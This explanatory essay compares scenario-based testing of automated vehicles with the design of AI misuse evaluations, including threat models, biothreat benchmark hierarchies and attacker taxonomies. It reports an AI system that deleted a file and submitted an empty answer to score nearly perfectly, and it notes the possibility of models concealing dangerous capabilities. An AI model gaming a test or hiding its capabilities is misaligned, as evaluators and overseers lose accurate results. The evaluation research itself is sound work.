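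Functional scenarios fall outside the definition because a sentence in ordinary language has no exact set of permitted events. ASAM acknowledges that turning one into an abstract scenario often depends on experience or subjective interpretation. One of its own examples of an abstract scenario is "An aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle", but someone still has to define "aggressive". Even a simple condition can change between code and ordinary language. In another example, ASAM's code requires a road with at least two lanes, while the explanation beneath it mentions more than two.

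### A map and a formula

Neurohr and colleagues put the levels on a mathematical footing. They start from concrete scenarios in the sense of complete records. A logical scenario is then a map

*L*: *X* → *C*,

where *X* is the parameter space and *C* the set of all concrete scenarios. The map relies on a fixed set of deterministic models, which calculate how each vehicle moves from its starting point. In the paper's simplest example, a car starts at position 0 and drives for ten seconds at a constant speed *x* between 1 and 3. For *x* = 2, the map gives the drive in which the car's position at time *t* is 2*t*.

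An abstract scenario consists of a formula λ and a world model, which is itself a list of formulas ω₁, …, ωₙ about how the actors can behave. It permits the concrete scenarios that satisfy all of them together:

λ ∧ ω₁ ∧ … ∧ ωₙ.

The formulas use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually" to ordinary logic. The paper's example again uses the object that starts at (−50, 100) with velocity (10, −5). The formula requires this start and also requires that within 20 seconds the object eventually either reaches (150, 0) at the same velocity or comes to rest at (0, 0). An object that keeps its velocity reaches (150, 0) after 20 seconds, so that drive qualifies. Any drive that comes to rest at (0, 0) within that time also qualifies, whatever its route. The paper leaves the world model empty in this example, so the object's position doesn't have to change in line with its velocity. In a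 real test, the world model has to exclude such physically impossible motion.

### Expressiveness and effort

ASAM states that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because endless locations, speeds and delays are possible on any map, and the dependencies between them would require infinitely many sets of ranges. Neurohr and colleagues, by contrast, think the two kinds of scenario are probably equally expressive for all practical purposes.

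Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a logical scenario. ASAM's definition gives each parameter a range, so the permitted combinations of two parameters form a rectangle. In the earlier car-and-truck example, requiring the truck to be ahead cuts off a corner of the rectangle at an angle. No finite number of smaller rectangles can fill the remaining shape exactly, although many small ones can come close. Neurohr and colleagues allow a parameter space of any shape, so they need only one logical scenario.

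The researchers sketch a proof that some abstract scenarios have no logical equivalent. They imagine a scenario that can branch in two at every instant of continuous time. This produces more possible histories than there are real numbers, so no finite list of numerical parameters could label them all. The argument fails if time advances in steps, as it does in a simulator. It also seems to conflict with the paper's requirement that concrete scenarios be piecewise continuous, since a history that may flip at every instant is not. The researchers also show that an abstract scenario can reproduce any logical one. The formula leaves the parameter value open at the start and then requires the behaviour that the model would produce for that value.

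The practical difference between abstract and logical scenarios is how much work they take to write. Suppose a scenario has *n* steps and can continue in two ways at each step. An abstract scenario can cover all 2ⁿ courses of events, more than a million for *n* = 20, with a formula of constant length that forbids none of them. Neurohr and colleagues show that a logical scenario needs either 2ⁿ models or a parameter space with 2ⁿ values. This overstates the author's work, since *n* yes-or-no parameters are enough to describe that space. The harder job is to build a model that obeys every combination of them, as the tractor example shows. With an abstract scenario, the author does not have to build this model, but the software that finds the runs has to handle the complexity instead.

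### Sampling and monitoring

Drawing test cases from a logical scenario is easy because a program only has to pick values from the ranges. Neurohr and colleagues report that it can usually generate thousands of concrete scenarios in seconds, though it still has to run them. For an abstract scenario, the program has to solve a system of constraints. Some logics for writing constraints are so expressive that no algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists, so toolmakers use simpler ones.

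For monitoring, however, abstract scenarios have the advantage. The engineer has a recording, perhaps from a test drive, and wants to know whether it belongs to a given scenario. A program can check whether the recording satisfies an abstract scenario's formula, but for a logical scenario it has to find parameter values that would have produced the recording. This is trivial for the car at constant speed, where a recorded position of 2*t* means that *x* = 2. But if nobody knows which model governed the recorded drivers, it can be as hard as solving a non-linear partial differential equation.

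Engineers therefore often derive logical scenarios from recorded traffic and use them to generate tests, while experts tend to write abstract scenarios to express general knowledge such as traffic rules.

### Before and after the run

Neurohr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concrete scenario, the description before a run and the record after it. ASAM calls the first attribute-level and the second trajectory-level. In an attribute-level scenario, the user has specified every attribute, but software still has to work out the vehicles' movements. A trajectory-level scenario gives the position and state of every actor at every moment. Mathematically, an attribute-level scenario fixes the starting scene but not the models, so each choice of models produces its own record.

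ASAM's cut-in scenario shows the difference. All its numbers are fixed, but the second car changes lanes only once it is 20 m ahead of the car under test. It starts 100 m behind, so it has to gain 120 m. If the car under test stays at 100 km/h, the second car is 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) faster and cuts in after about 43 seconds. If the car under test drives at 90 km/h from the start, the cut-in comes after about 22 seconds. If it instead moves to the left lane at the outset and overtakes the vehicle ahead at 110 km/h, the second car stays 100 m behind and never cuts in. The same file thus produces three different tests, and the third does not include the situation the engineers wanted to study.

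The recording of a test can also vary for reasons unrelated to the car under test. ASAM's *Movement actions* chapter warns that observed speeds and positions may differ from those specified, and that the difference can depend on whether testers use a simple simulation, a complex one or a real vehicle. Engineers who compare two systems on nominally the same concrete scenario therefore need to compare the recordings as well as the input files.

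ASAM's rules for the DSL separate the question of whether a recording belongs to the scenario from the question of whether the car passed. Testers apply the pass criteria only to recordings that belong. If the vehicle under test itself breaks the scenario's constraints, the run counts as neither a pass nor a fail. This keeps irrelevant runs out of the results, but it can also hide failures. If the car under test hits the vehicle ahead before the cut-in begins, the recording doesn't belong to a cut-in scenario, and a tester who discards such runs won't count the crash.

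The same distinction applies to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a command line. The task specification fixes the prompt, tools and starting files, like an attribute-level scenario, and the transcript records what the agent did and how its environment responded, like a trajectory-level one. Two runs of the same specification can diverge after the first step, because many models generate text partly at random and each command can change what the agent sees next. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can exploit a flaw in a server. In one run the agent finds the flaw but fails to exploit it, while in another it deletes a file it needs and never reaches the server. Both runs end without a break-in, but only the first tests whether the agent can exploit the flaw, and the evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

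## From a misuse threat model to a test prompt

Evaluators start from a decision that somebody has to make about a model. They then describe who might misuse the model and identify the abilities that such a person would need from it. Finally, they write the task specification for an AI agent, including its prompt, tools and starting files. Vehicle engineers have agreed names for their stages, but AI evaluators use several partial schemes, each with its own terms.

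### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues work through one example. A decision maker is considering whether to allow deployment of an AI system and fears it could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The example has five steps, and each narrows what the evaluators have to test.

| Step | Choice in the example | What evaluators can now leave out |
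|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow deployment. Experts will analyse the results. Only the coming year and the decision maker's own state matter. | Infrastructure elsewhere. If the state has no nuclear plants, nobody has to write a nuclear scenario. |
| Threat model | Software developers without security expertise use the system to attack critical infrastructure. | Attackers who are already security experts |
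| Risk scenario | The developer works for the operator of the infrastructure, in any sector. | Attackers from outside |
| Critical capability | Moving from one computer to others in the operator's network while still being able to run harmful code | General programming and basic knowledge of the infrastructure, which the developer already has, and research on the target from outside |
| Threshold | The system writes code that achieves this and causes damage 10% of the time. | Code that basic security products would stop before it did any harm |

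The capability in the fourth row depends on the attacker in the third row being an insider. An outsider would first have to learn about the target and get into its network, so an evaluator worried about outsiders would test other abilities as well. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on abilities that are a bottleneck for attackers, make up the hardest part of the work, or would let them attack on a much larger scale.

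Evaluators who skip these steps may test the wrong thing. Several have taken tasks from CSAW, a hacking competition, although some of its challenges, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with security.

A threshold must be reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the threat, and experts who see the results must be able to agree on whether the system has exceeded it. Gekker and colleagues want any argument about its meaning to happen while evaluators are designing the test. In their example, the 10% threshold applies to a series of attempts, whereas a single drive can meet or miss the cruise-control criteria of Steimle and colleagues. A system that succeeds in exactly 10% of independent attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures would not establish that a system's success rate is below 10%.

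The threshold also does not specify which network the system has to attack or how well the operator has defended it. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing against security products that meet the certification required of infrastructure in the decision maker's state. This sets a minimum level of defence, but real operators will exceed it by different amounts.

Developers' public descriptions of attackers are often much vaguer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions in twelve developers' safety frameworks. One developer describes an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate. Others write of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and four describe no attacker for either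 cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording that connects the attacker to the test. The sample describes a small group of attackers with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. Stating this assumption explains why a test of a model's laboratory advice is relevant to the threat and shows readers who disagree what to dispute.

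Under EU law, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. The July 2025 version of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to develop risk scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail, for each systemic risk they identify. It does not prescribe parameters or ranges, so scenarios written entirely in words appear to be enough.

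### The levels of the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) provides a much more detailed hierarchy for attacks with bacteria. It divides such an attack into categories, elements, tasks and queries, from which evaluators write prompts.

| Level | Contents | Number | Who wrote it |
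|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Broad areas of activity, such as acquisition or production | 9 | The research team made a draft, and ten biosecurity experts revised it. |
| Elements | Components of a category | 27 | The same |
| Tasks | Activities that an attacker would have to complete, or that would improve the chance of success | 117 | The same ten experts |
| Queries | Questions that an attacker might ask in order to complete a task | 1,361, selected from 2,991 | Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology |
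| Prompts | The exact text that evaluators enter into a model | 1,010, selected from more than 7,000 | Prompt writers and role-players, with further prompts from existing benchmarks |

The ten experts came from universities, policy institutes and government, including the FBI. The researchers had planned to describe the attack as a chain of steps, but the experts' comments showed that an attacker might take different routes or return to earlier stages, so they called the result a schema. The experts then listed tasks for each element. Their instructions were to leave out anything that attackers with other weapons would also have to do, and to choose activities that would remain necessary for at least five years, so that the list would not become outdated with every new technology.

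They also labelled each task as essential to an attack or merely helpful, and as technical or operational. They recorded whether it depends on the bacterium, on the attacker's objective or on the route taken to acquire, produce or deliver the weapon, and estimated how much an AI model could help, from not at all to extensively.

The researchers wanted queries from people who knew as little biology as many attackers would. They assigned every task to at least three writers, including at least one expert. Tasks where the experts expected AI to help extensively went to five writers, including at least two experts. Each writer aimed for about 5 to 15 queries per task. The researchers then removed queries that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, and merged duplicates. They also set aside queries about terrorism in general and some that were already specific enough to serve as prompts.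 This reduced the average from about 26 queries per task to 12. Acquisition and production account for 40% of the remaining queries, and attack enhancement, the smallest category, accounts for 2%.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team obtained its prompts. Some participants wrote them online, others produced them while playing attackers, and the team took more from existing benchmarks. The team then removed duplicates and kept the prompts most likely to reveal uplift.

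The hierarchy lets evaluators trace each prompt back to a task and add up results by task, element or category. A single overall score can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that answers only a quarter of a benchmark's questions. If those questions cover one task almost completely, the model may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The researchers published the categories but withheld the details of four, and they share the full task list only with vetted users because someone could use it to plan an attack. The PEGASUS partners did not face this problem with their database of motorway scenarios, which they built for the whole industry to use.

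Ackerman and colleagues' categories reflect what an attacker would have to do. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use biological design tools, instead derives eight risk categories from policy documents, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the design of the first scenarios, with help from language models.

### Kinds of attack and parts of an attack

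None of these schemes is based on the driving levels. Gekker and colleagues draw on earlier work about AI evaluation, Ackerman and colleagues on studies of biological terrorism, and Zhang on research about terrorists and hackers. Zhang also uses industrial standards as a model, but chooses ISO 9000 on quality management rather than the standards for vehicle testing. Others may have proposed the driving hierarchy for AI evaluation, but these works do not mention it, so the reader has to use the definitions to work out how the schemes correspond to it.

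Under ASAM's definition of refinement, every case of the narrower scenario is also a case of the broader one. Gekker and colleagues' step from threat model to risk scenario meets this definition, because developers who work for the operator are a subset of developers in general. Their next step, to travelling through a network, does not meet it, because that is only one part of an insider attack and a person could do it for other reasons, for example as an authorised tester.

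The levels of the biothreat framework also divide a whole into parts, at least down to the queries. Production is part of an attack, and a task is part of production. Lower levels describe smaller activities, but not necessarily more measurable ones, and a query is still an ordinary sentence. A driving scenario, by contrast, includes the same vehicles at every level from functional to concrete, and only their description becomes more detailed.

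A car that is safe throughout a scenario is also safe in any refinement of it. But an attack may still succeed if a model can't help with one of its tasks, because the task may be optional or the attacker may be able to do it without help. The experts' labels show which tasks are essential. Whether an attacker needs help with those tasks depends on the attacker's knowledge and money, which the labels don't record.

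In *ABC-Bench*, a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend that each task correspond to one step on a path to harm, so that evaluators can use the results together to estimate a model's chances of completing the whole path. Their benchmark has three such tasks, with up to ten variants each, and they note that it does not cover every step.

Even a complete set of separate tasks would not test how one step affects the next. If a model completes each of three steps in 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it completes all three in about 51% of cases (0.8³). But a flawed result from the first step would normally make the second harder, and a separate test of the second step can miss this by starting from a sound input. A driving simulation includes this effect because the car continues from the position its earlier reaction left it in.

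### The comparison level by level

| Driving tests | Closest counterpart in misuse evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | Threat model or risk scenario | Evaluators have no common vocabulary for attackers and targets. |
| Abstract scenario | Task with a fixed starting point and a goal that software can check | The model under test supplies the course of events. |
| Logical scenario | Prompt with blanks, or attacker profile with ranges | Many of the values are names or ranks. |
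| Concrete scenario | Finished prompt, with fixed tools and limits | The exact wording is part of the input. |
| Test case | The same, with a scoring rule and a threshold | A high score is a sign of danger. |

Threat models and risk scenarios are functional scenarios because they are written in words. Gekker and colleagues describe risk scenarios as applications of threat modelling to concrete situations, but they are not concrete in the sense used in driving tests. For example, "a developer employed by the operator" does not specify how much the developer knows or how long the attack may take. The categories, elements, tasks and queries of the biothreat framework are also written in words, but each describes only part of a scenario.

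The closest equivalent of an abstract scenario is a capture-the-flag task, in which a participant has to find text hidden in a computer system. The evaluator sets up the system and checks the answer but doesn't specify how to find it, much as the tractor scenario required only that three cars start behind the tractor and end in front of it. However, software works out what the surrounding traffic will do before or during a driving test, whereas most of the events in a capture-the-flag task come from the model under test.

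Both kinds of description can allow unintended solutions. The OpenSCENARIO code for overtaking allowed a car to pass on the wrong side. Similarly, Gekker and colleagues report a debugging task in which an AI system had to output the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and received a nearly perfect score. They therefore recommend mapping every kind of output that would pass, to rule out an easier route than the intended one.

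The AI schemes are least developed at the logical level. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of its prompts. The first names a particular bacterium and place where relevant. The second replaces the bacterium with a generic label, "Bacteria X", and the third does the same for cities and states. Users replace these labels with their own choices, so each label is a free parameter. In one batch of the pilot, the researchers replaced "Bacteria X" with one of three bacteria, chosen at random for each prompt. Running every prompt with all three would have taken up to 3,030 prompts instead of 1,010.

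Such a template is a logical scenario with very few parameters. The experts' task labels include the bacterium, the attacker's objective and the route, but the templates have no blanks for the last two. If either matters, it is part of the fixed wording.

Changing a value can also invalidate an earlier check. The first version names the bacterium for which the researchers had already checked whether the prompt could reveal uplift. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the amount and type of public information differ between bacteria, and that a model's ability may differ as a result. Ordinary searches may be enough to answer the prompt for one bacterium but not for another, so users who change the name would have to repeat the check.

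At the concrete level, a complete specification includes the prompt, tools, starting files, model version and any limits on time or attempts. A driving test is the same whether its file gives a distance as 90 m or 0.09 km, but a model receives the words themselves. In the biothreat pilot, the model occasionally mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts. Gekker and colleagues report that even minor changes, such as a different code style or added irrelevant information, can noticeably alter a model's success rate.

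Evaluators need a criterion for judging responses to turn a prompt into a test case. The biothreat prompts come without model answers, partly because publishing them would be dangerous. Instead, specialists rate each response on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and safety. Two panels could therefore reach different verdicts on the same response, whereas anyone who applies the cruise-control criteria to the recording will reach the same verdict.

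### Attackers as parameters

Zhang's taxonomy gives evaluators a fuller set of parameters for the attacker in the scenario. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What separates the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Enters prompts through existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible | Descriptions |
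| Prior knowledge of the subject | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Descriptions |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members | Descriptions, with rough head counts |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Descriptions |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Dollars |
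| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Time |

A profile assigns a tier to every attribute. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so there are 4 × 5⁵ = 12,500 profiles. Evaluators may also give a range of tiers, such as all time horizons up to a month, in which case the profile has the form of a logical scenario. Even a profile with one tier per attribute is not yet concrete, because a tier can cover a wide range. For example, the second financial tier runs from $1,000 to $50,000 and includes the $15,000 in the sample text of *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

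Zhang treats the attributes as independent, so every combination of tiers is a valid profile, including an institution with more than a hundred members and less than $1,000. The truck example had the same problem until Menzel and colleagues required the truck to be ahead of the car. Evaluators who generate attacker profiles automatically would also need conditions that rule out implausible combinations but not unusual attackers who could exist.

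Zhang's two worked examples also assign tiers that don't match their descriptions. One describes a graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces. The definitions put this person in the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the profile uses the second, which is for people who run their own models. The other describes a small criminal group with "intermediate" AI skills but puts it in the "advanced" tier. If Zhang, who wrote the scale, can place a description one tier off, separate teams of evaluators will probably disagree more often. A trial in which several people code the same descriptions would measure how often.

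A test also has to reproduce the attacker's attributes. Zhang proposes representing prior knowledge by giving the model hints for steps that the attacker could manage alone, money by the amount of computation the evaluators pay for, and organisation by several people working over many sessions. These translations need as much justification as the translation of "follows" into an inequality. For instance, giving a model hints is only a rough substitute for a knowledgeable person deciding what to ask next.

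### Eighty-one versions of the insider case

The insider example can be written as a small logical scenario. The four parameters below and their values are illustrative and do not come from Gekker and colleagues.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security skill | None | One course | One year of practice |
| Time available | One day | One week | One month |
| The AI system's tools | Text only | Can run code | Can run code and search the internet |
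| Strength of the defence | Legal minimum | Industry average | Best available |

Three values for each of four parameters give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. An evaluator who fixes skill, time and tools and tries all three defences covers 3 of them, or less than 4%. Repeating every combination ten times to account for randomness in the model's output would take 810 runs. Testing all 81 is hardly feasible if the evaluator also needs people to play the developer, some of them for a month at a time.

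If more skill, time and tools could only make success more likely, and a stronger defence could only make it less likely, the evaluator could test far fewer combinations. The most favourable combination for the attacker is high skill, a month, all the tools and the weakest defence. A system that stayed below the threshold there would stay below it in the other 80 combinations. A system that exceeded the threshold with the fewest advantages and against the strongest defence would exceed it in every combination. Many evaluators rely on the first of these inferences when they give a model every advantage they can and treat the result as an upper limit.

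More help does not always improve a model's score. Earlier ABC-Bench prompts gave more advice on method, which helped the models of the time, but Liu and colleagues found that later models did better with a simpler prompt and less guidance. If evaluators use hints to represent a developer's skill, a higher skill setting could therefore lower the score. Additional tools could also distract a model or lead it to misleading information.

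The argument also depends on what the evaluator measures. Suppose a beginner succeeds in 1% of attempts alone and 10% with the AI system, while an experienced person goes from 40% to 60%. Using Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, the uplift is 10 for the beginner and 1.5 for the experienced person. But the experienced person gains more additional successes per hundred attempts, 20 against 9. The skill level that is most worrying for total success may therefore not be the most worrying for uplift, and an upper limit for one measure does not apply to the other.

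### Units, order and the choice of ranges

Engineers can test any curve radius between 1,000 m and 2,000 m, even if the car's behaviour changes suddenly somewhere in that range. Of the four insider parameters, only time has intermediate values that can be tested in this way.

Evaluators can rank levels of skill and defence. They can say that a year of practice is more than one course, but not that it is three times as much, and they can't calculate a midpoint between the two. The sets of tools in the table are ranked because each set includes the previous one. An AI system that can search the internet but can't run code would not fit into that order.

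The blanks in the biothreat prompts are filled with names, which have no inherent order, so a third bacterium can't be assumed to fall between two that were tested. Evaluators could instead use measurable properties of each bacterium as parameters, such as how much researchers have published about it. They would then have to show that these properties explain the differences in the model's performance.

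The ranges for many driving parameters come from traffic recordings, road-building guidelines or the operational design domain. The sources for AI misuse are more varied. In the insider case, the decision maker's jurisdiction and the required certification limit the targets and defences. Experts and other volunteers supplied the tasks and queries in the biothreat framework, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, none of the participants has ever planned or carried out a biological attack.

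Zhang had data for two of the six attributes. The lower financial tiers rest mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which fell in the lowest two tiers. The time tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases and on records of how long intruders went undetected in computer networks. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism cases cover preparation, while the network records start only once the intruder is inside.

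Such data can show that a tier is realistic, but a few hundred cases are far too few to estimate a probability for each of 12,500 profiles. Most of the cases also involve attackers who did not have today's AI systems. A model that makes an attack faster or cheaper could change the range of time and money attackers need, so evaluators would have to revise the parameters partly because of the system they are testing.

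### The model as tool and as test object

In a motorway test, the automated car is both the system under test and an actor in the scenario. It controls its own braking, and engineers judge the result. In the insider case, the developer is the main actor and the AI system is a tool. The system may be dangerous only when the person using it can tell a working answer from a wrong one.

Driver assistance is a closer comparison to AI misuse than the highway chauffeur, because the outcome depends on both the system and the driver who supervises it. Engineers who test driver assistance have to include the driver's attention and reactions in the scenario or make assumptions about them. An uplift trial similarly includes real people. A prompt benchmark leaves the person out, and a test of an autonomous agent puts the model in the attacker's role.

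Success also means something different in a capability test, where an AI system shows that it is dangerous by completing the task. In a driving test, engineers want the automated car to pass, and a crash is a failure. Both kinds of tester look for runs with dangerous outcomes, so they can use similar search methods, but mistakes in the test affect them differently. A crash caused by a faulty simulator gives engineers a failure to investigate, but when a faulty task prevents a model from succeeding, the result looks reassuring and evaluators have less reason to look for the fault.

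Ordinary restrictions can have the same effect. Some evaluators cut off internet access for safety, but Gekker and colleagues note that real attackers usually have it. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that larger computing budgets went with higher success rates in cyber tasks, and that evaluations with smaller budgets had therefore underestimated what attackers could achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also raises the possibility that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, in which case their low scores would look the same as any other low scores.

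Pass and fail have their usual meaning again when evaluators test the model together with its safeguards. If the safeguards are supposed to block harmful requests, a harmful answer is a failure of the system, as a crash is in a driving test. Ackerman and colleagues let users of their benchmark choose whether to test a model with or without its safeguards, so the same prompt can belong to two test cases, one for the model alone and one for the model with its safeguards. A detailed and accurate answer shows a dangerous capability in the first and a failed safeguard in the second. A refusal in the second is a pass, but it reveals little about what the model could do without the safeguards.

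## Whether the list of scenarios is complete

Each logical scenario covers one kind of situation, such as a cut-in, so engineers need a list of scenarios to test a vehicle for its operational design domain. The list is complete if every situation the vehicle can meet in that domain belongs to a scenario on it. Coverage is the share of situations in a defined set that the tests have reached. Testers who try every combination of speed and distance for a cut-in have fully covered that scenario. The list is still incomplete if nobody thought to include a driver going the wrong way.

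A complete list supports this argument:

1. Every situation in the domain belongs to a scenario on the list, or engineers have a good reason for leaving it out.
2. The vehicle has passed tests that represent every scenario on the list.
3. The vehicle is therefore safe enough throughout the domain.

The second premise depends on how testers choose values within each scenario. The first premise is easy to satisfy with a useless list. For a motorway pilot, the single entry "driving on a motorway" makes a complete list, but no practical set of tests could represent it. Narrower scenarios are easier to represent but make it harder to know that none is missing.

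*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses "coverage" and "completeness" differently. There, "coverage" includes whether the collected scenarios reflect all relevant aspects of the domain, while "completeness" refers only to whether details are missing, such as the path of a vehicle that the sensors did not record.

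### Lists from experts and lists from data

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, reviewed the literature and listed 16 conditions that scenario-based testing needs evidence for. Four of them (SE1 to SE4) concern how engineers draw up the list of scenarios, and one of the general conditions (G3) concerns how long that list stays valid.

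| Condition | What engineers have to show | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SE1 | Experts worked systematically, with the support of automated analysis. | People can't think through every combination of circumstances. |
| SE2 | The process can identify all relevant phenomena. | A recording reveals a phenomenon only if the data format has a place for it or somebody notices it. |
| SE3 | The recordings come from representative places and suitable devices, and the probabilities derived from them are valid. | Traffic at one site may differ from traffic in the rest of the domain. |
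| SE4 | The scenarios exhaust the space of possibilities, or there is an argument for each omission. | Otherwise the tests say nothing about what is missing. |
| G3 | The process can adapt to changes in the real world. | A list can be complete when engineers write it and incomplete when the car goes on sale. |

Experts start from traffic law, system specifications and existing scenarios. They can include events that no camera has recorded, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that even systematic methods can't guarantee that experts will identify everything relevant. Experts can use the six-layer model as a reminder to consider the weather, for instance, but Scholtes and colleagues call their table of examples for the layers incomplete.

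Lists mined from traffic data depend less on experts' imagination, but they are complete only if everything that matters appears in the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues tested how much of one data set a short list could account for. They used highD, a public collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under test. A program then searched for ten categories of scenario, such as a cut-in or a slower vehicle ahead, and found more than 200,000 examples.

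None of the ten categories applied at about 25% of the recorded moments, either because no other vehicle was doing anything on the list or because there was no other vehicle. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would have raised coverage to 100%. The researchers warn, however, that two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also achieve 100% coverage.

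To check the list against the domain, they gave each scenario tags and counted how often each tag occurred in each category. With *L* tags, *C* categories and a target of *n* examples for each pair, the measure is

coverage(*n*) = (sum of min(*n*, examples found) over all pairs) / (*n* × *L* × *C*).

The minimum prevents thousands of ordinary examples from making up for a missing one. The 18 tags and 10 categories form 180 pairs, and every pair had at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. But all 18 tags describe the type, position, speed or movement of vehicles. None describes rain or roadworks, so the score would have been the same even if the recordings contained neither.

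Neurohr and colleagues note that a complete classification does not by itself reduce the work, because testers still have to test every class. Testers reduce the work by leaving classes out, and they have to justify each omission separately. For example, they can leave out village crossroads when testing a motorway pilot because these are outside its operational design domain, but not merely because no crossroads appear in the recordings.

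### How many recordings are enough

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a statistical rule for when to stop looking for new types of scenario. It treats the search as a coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random football stickers a collector must buy to own every player. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and its type to the player shown on it. Engineers don't know how many types of scenario exist, whereas the collector knows how many players there are.

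Hauer and colleagues therefore add one imaginary type to the known ones and assume a probability *p* for it. They scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They repeat this many times and take *S*, the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations. Engineers who have recorded more than *S* scenarios without meeting a new type can conclude, with 95% confidence, that they have not missed any type with probability *p* or more.

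If the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, Kalra and Paddock's formula for test miles gives nearly the same answer. For a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the number needed is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

The simulation with 15 known types gave 2,991. Very rare types are as hard to rule out as very rare crashes, but traffic recordings have two advantages over test miles. Ordinary cars and drones can collect them, and they remain usable when developers change the software.

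In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the highD dataset. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second recordings and used it to sort them into categories, repeating the sorting with different numbers of categories. The table compares their results with those of Hauer and colleagues for a hypothetical scenario type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

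| Known types | Origin of the types and their frequencies | Scenarios needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Invented, motorway | 2,991 |
| 45 | Invented, motorway | 3,001 |
| 30 | Invented, city, with 15 very rare types | 46,007 |
| 64 | highD | 3,853 |
| 128 | highD | 29,986 |
| 253 | highD | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues regard their results as contradicting Hauer and colleagues' conclusion that the number of known types hardly matters, but the frequency of the rarest type, known or imaginary, explains both sets of numbers. Although the invented city has only 30 types, it needs more scenarios than any other case in the table, because its rarest known types are much rarer than 1 in 1,000. When a program divides the same recordings into more categories, some categories become very small. The 29,986 figure is about three times 9,841, as expected if the smallest of the 128 categories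 contained a single recording.

If any type has turned up only once, the method therefore requires about three times as many recordings, however many there already are. This is sensible, because types that appear only once are a sign that others are missing. Suppose that 100 unknown types each make up 1 in 100,000 situations. A set of 30,000 recordings will contain about 26 of them, mostly once each, and miss the other 74, which together account for 1 in 1,350 situations.

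The statistics hold only if the recordings are independent and come from the whole domain. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their recordings so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight were about equally common. This helps to train a network, but the frequencies no longer match real traffic. They also ran fewer simulations than the method requires and call their results approximate.

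### The catalogues in standards and law

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance on evaluating automated vehicles on motorways and similar roads. It groups critical scenarios by the source of the difficulty, with separate annexes for other traffic (such as a lorry cutting in), perception (such as low sun in the camera) and vehicle control (such as a gust of wind). Engineers then combine the risk factors to derive scenarios.

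This division makes it harder to overlook a whole kind of danger, but the factors within each group still come from people and data. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* includes an annex that uses national accident data to verify the coverage of its traffic scenarios, with separate results for cyclists and pedestrians. Such a check can expose a missing scenario, but it can't reveal accidents that only automated cars would have, because the recorded accidents mostly involve human drivers.

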